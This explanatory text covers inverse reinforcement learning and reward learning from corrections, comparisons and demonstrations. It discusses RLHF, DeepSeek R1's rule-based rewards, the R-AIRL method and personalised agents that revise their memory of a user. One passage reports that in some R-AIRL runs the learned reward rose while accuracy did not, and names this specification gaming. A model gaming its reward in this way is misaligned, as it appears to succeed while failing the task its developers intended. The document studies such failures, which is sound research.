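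Finally, people decide whether the result is good enough to use. A natural test of an inferred reward is how well it predicts held-out choices, but a reward that predicts drivers well also predicts their dangerous habits. The 2026 survey cites a 2023 study by Lu and colleagues, in which combining behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning led to 38% fewer safety failures in driving than imitation alone. That method does not infer a reward, but its success suggests that demonstrations alone left out something important about safety, which a test of prediction might have missed. Better inference can reduce the number of failed tests, but it can't replace testing, because a test is only useful if it relies on evidence that the inference didn't use.

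### Corrections and comparisons as further evidence

A person who pushes a robot arm away from its planned path is also giving evidence about the reward. One simple way to use it is to change the weights in the direction of the correction:

new weights = old weights + α · (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

where α determines the size of the change. This is the update step of maximum-entropy IRL, with the planned path in place of the predicted behaviour.

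Suppose an arm carries a cup 30 cm above a table, and someone pushes it down to 10 cm, which also lengthens the path from 100 to 105 cm. With a learning rate of α = 0.01, the weight on height falls by 0.2, so the arm will stay lower. The weight on length rises by 0.05, so the arm will also penalize long paths slightly less, although the person probably only cared about the height. A correction shows where the current reward fails, but the robot still has to work out which effects of the correction the person intended. The correction also shows only that the new path is better than the old one, not that it is the best.

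Comparisons let people judge behaviour that they can't demonstrate. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues published a method for training agents on a reward learned from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues combined such comparisons with demonstrations in Atari games. Methods that learn from comparisons usually use the same formula that T-REX applies to rankings.

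Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that IRL treats a demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have done, while a comparison is a choice between two options. The models are equivalent if only two options exist. In practice, comparisons avoid one source of error because the researcher knows exactly which options the person saw. They can also include bad behaviour that no demonstrator would produce, such as a boat circling for points.

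### Language models

Text generation can also be described as a decision problem. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. The dynamics are known, since each token is added to the end of the text. Only the reward is missing, because qualities such as helpfulness are hard to express as a formula. Choosing the discount factor also requires judgement. With γ = 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as one of 300. With γ = 0.999, the short answer is worth 74% of its original reward and the long one almost nothing.

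Developers usually start with demonstrations. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to reproduce answers written by people or by a stronger model. Zeng and colleagues identify this as behaviour cloning. They cite a proof that cloning need not get worse on long tasks if training finds the exact optimum, but training a neural network can't guarantee finding it.

Developers then learn a reward from people's comparisons of answers, and train the model to maximise

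average of r(x, y) − β · D(π‖π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the learned reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model's new policy and π_ref is its policy before this stage. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the second term penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If the old model was equally likely to give either of two answers and their rewards differ by 1, the new one prefers the better answer 88% of the time with β = 0.5 and almost always with β = 0.1. By choosing β, developers decide how far to trust the learned reward. Zeng and colleagues report that models trained this way generally do better than models that only had supervised fine-tuning, and that comparisons are typically cheaper to collect than demonstrations.

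People who compare answers may disagree in ways that no reward can represent. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, three people rank three answers from best to worst. One ranks them 3, 1, 2, another 2, 3, 1, and the third 1, 2, 3. Two thirds of them prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. To fit these comparisons, a reward would need a gap of ln 2 in favour of the preferred answer in each pair. This is impossible because answer 1 would have to score higher than 2, 2 higher than 3, and 3 higher than 1. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward. The same pooling problem arises with a single animal whose goals change.

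Developers can do without a learned reward when a program can check the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 partly by running test cases on code and checking answers to mathematical problems. Zeng and colleagues list the rewards used in one reproduction of this work: 1 for correct formatting or −1 for incorrect formatting, plus 2 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for a missing or unreadable one. Rewards like these don't measure whether a solution stays in one language, so a correct, well-formatted solution earns 3 even if it switches languages halfway through. A version of R1 trained only on rules of this kind did mix languages, and DeepSeek added training stages with demonstrations and comparisons to fix the problem.

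### Rewards inferred from expert answers

Demonstrations can also provide a reward for a language model. Zeng and colleagues describe a method that adjusts the reward so that demonstrated answers score higher than the model's own, trains the model to earn more of that reward, then repeats both steps. The method always treats the demonstration as the better answer, which is a problem if the demonstrator makes mistakes or the model becomes better than the demonstrator.

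*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) partly avoids this problem with a method called R-AIRL. A second network, the critic, learns to tell good reasoning from bad. The good examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's solutions that reach the same final answer. The bad examples are the model's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with errors added. The critic therefore can't succeed just by recognising the expert's style. The reward for a token is ln D − ln(1 − D), where D is the critic's probability that the reasoning is good.

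Fanconi and colleagues trained three small open models on sets of school mathematics, general science and medical questions. The table gives the percentage of held-out questions answered correctly after supervised fine-tuning and after R-AIRL with one judgement at the end of each solution:

| Model | Mathematics, fine-tuning | Mathematics, R-AIRL | Science, fine-tuning | Science, R-AIRL | Medicine, fine-tuning | Medicine, R-AIRL |
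|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 48.1 | 48.5 | 65.4 | 67.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 47.2 | 43.3 | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 67.4 | 68.9 |

R-AIRL did better in seven of the nine cases, but only the gains in mathematics are large. The other gains are under two points, and each score has a margin of error of about two points. The mathematics demonstrations were the only ones written by people. Some of the difference in mathematics could be because copying those solutions made models worse. Comparing the results with the models before training would show whether it did.

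More detailed rewards made training less stable. When the critic judged every token, Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score fell to 38.4%. In some runs the learned reward rose while accuracy did not, which is specification gaming against an inferred reward.

The critic was also useful after training. Fanconi and colleagues generated 16 solutions per question with each trained model and chose the one with the highest reward. This beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 cases. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the run that had fallen to 38.4%, but that model still scored well below its result with supervised fine-tuning. In another test, they changed one number or operation in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. For the Llama model, the drop was within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance.

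R-AIRL works without an external checker, but it needs a final answer to compare with the expert's. Two good essays or pieces of advice may have no such answer in common. Fanconi and colleagues tested the method only on arithmetic, medical and scientific reasoning, and they acknowledge that it takes more computation than supervised fine-tuning.

### Agents that keep revising what they know about a user

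All these training methods produce a fixed model, but a user's preferences change. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, leave the model unchanged and give it a written memory for each user. In their example, an agent asks Kate for her favourite drink and notes that it is Coke. The next day it brings her a Coke, but she tells it that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but she now wants coffee. After each correction, the agent looks for the most similar note. It rewrites that note if the similarity is above a threshold and otherwise adds a new one.

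Liang and colleagues argue that questions and corrections solve different problems. An agent can ask a question when it detects that it lacks information. When a preference has changed, the agent is still confident in the old one, so it doesn't ask. They prove that without corrections the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If the agent updates its memory after its first mistake following each change, and nothing else is ambiguous, it makes at most about K mistakes over K changes.

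They tested this with language models playing 40 users in household and office tasks and 20 in online shopping. The agents first learned each user's preferences, then the researchers changed the preferences and let the agents learn again. The table gives the percentage of successful tasks in tests without feedback after each round of learning:

| Feedback during learning | Household and office, original preferences | Household and office, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
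|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household and office tasks, agents that could only ask questions did worse after the change than agents with no memory, because they kept acting on outdated notes. Corrections prevented this. Adding questions to corrections helped only slightly in these tests, but it reduced mistakes during learning.

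Users tell these agents their preferences, so the agents do not infer a reward from behaviour. This avoids most of the ambiguity in IRL but requires people to notice mistakes and describe them accurately. The simulated users did so reliably, and in the shopping task a program named the exact feature that made a product unacceptable. Real users may accept the wrong drink without comment, or come to like it because the agent keeps bringing it. The agent also has to decide whether "I prefer tea" replaces the old note or applies only when Kate is sleepy. In the first case the reward has changed, and in the second the state must include whether she is sleepy. A similarity threshold set by the designers helps the agent decide between them.

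### Two readings of an adjustment

IRL was meant to spare people from setting rewards by hand. If engineers have to make the same adjustment each time they retrain a system, it is fair to conclude that the inferred reward was wrong. The repeated adjustment suggests that the features or the demonstrator model prevent the system from learning something that people can plainly see.

An adjustment, like a demonstration, is something people do because they want the agent to behave differently. Inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence of what its author intended, and a later change to that reward can be evidence too. The hand-tuned penalties in Google Maps show that such evidence can be useful even when it is not fully right. For cars, the penalties raised exact matches by about four percentage points worldwide, so the people who wrote them knew something about drivers. For two-wheelers,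 they slightly lowered exact matches but increased overlap. Barnes and colleagues used the penalties as the starting point for IRL and revised them using the recorded trips.

Engineers rarely record why they made an adjustment. An engineer might add two minutes to the cost of a street because drivers dislike it, the map has the wrong speed limit, residents have complained about traffic, or the route-finding software handles a junction badly. Only the first reason is a preference of the drivers, and only it should affect the cost of similar streets elsewhere. Treating every adjustment as a preference is the same mistake as treating every slip in a demonstration as deliberate. Engineers could prevent many of these errors by recording the reason for each change.

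Even a perfect system would need corrections if goals changed. A user who switches to a new favourite drink every month will have to correct even the best assistant about once a month, unless it predicts the change or asks at the right moment. Such a correction shows that the assistant's record is out of date, though the record may have been correct when the assistant wrote it.
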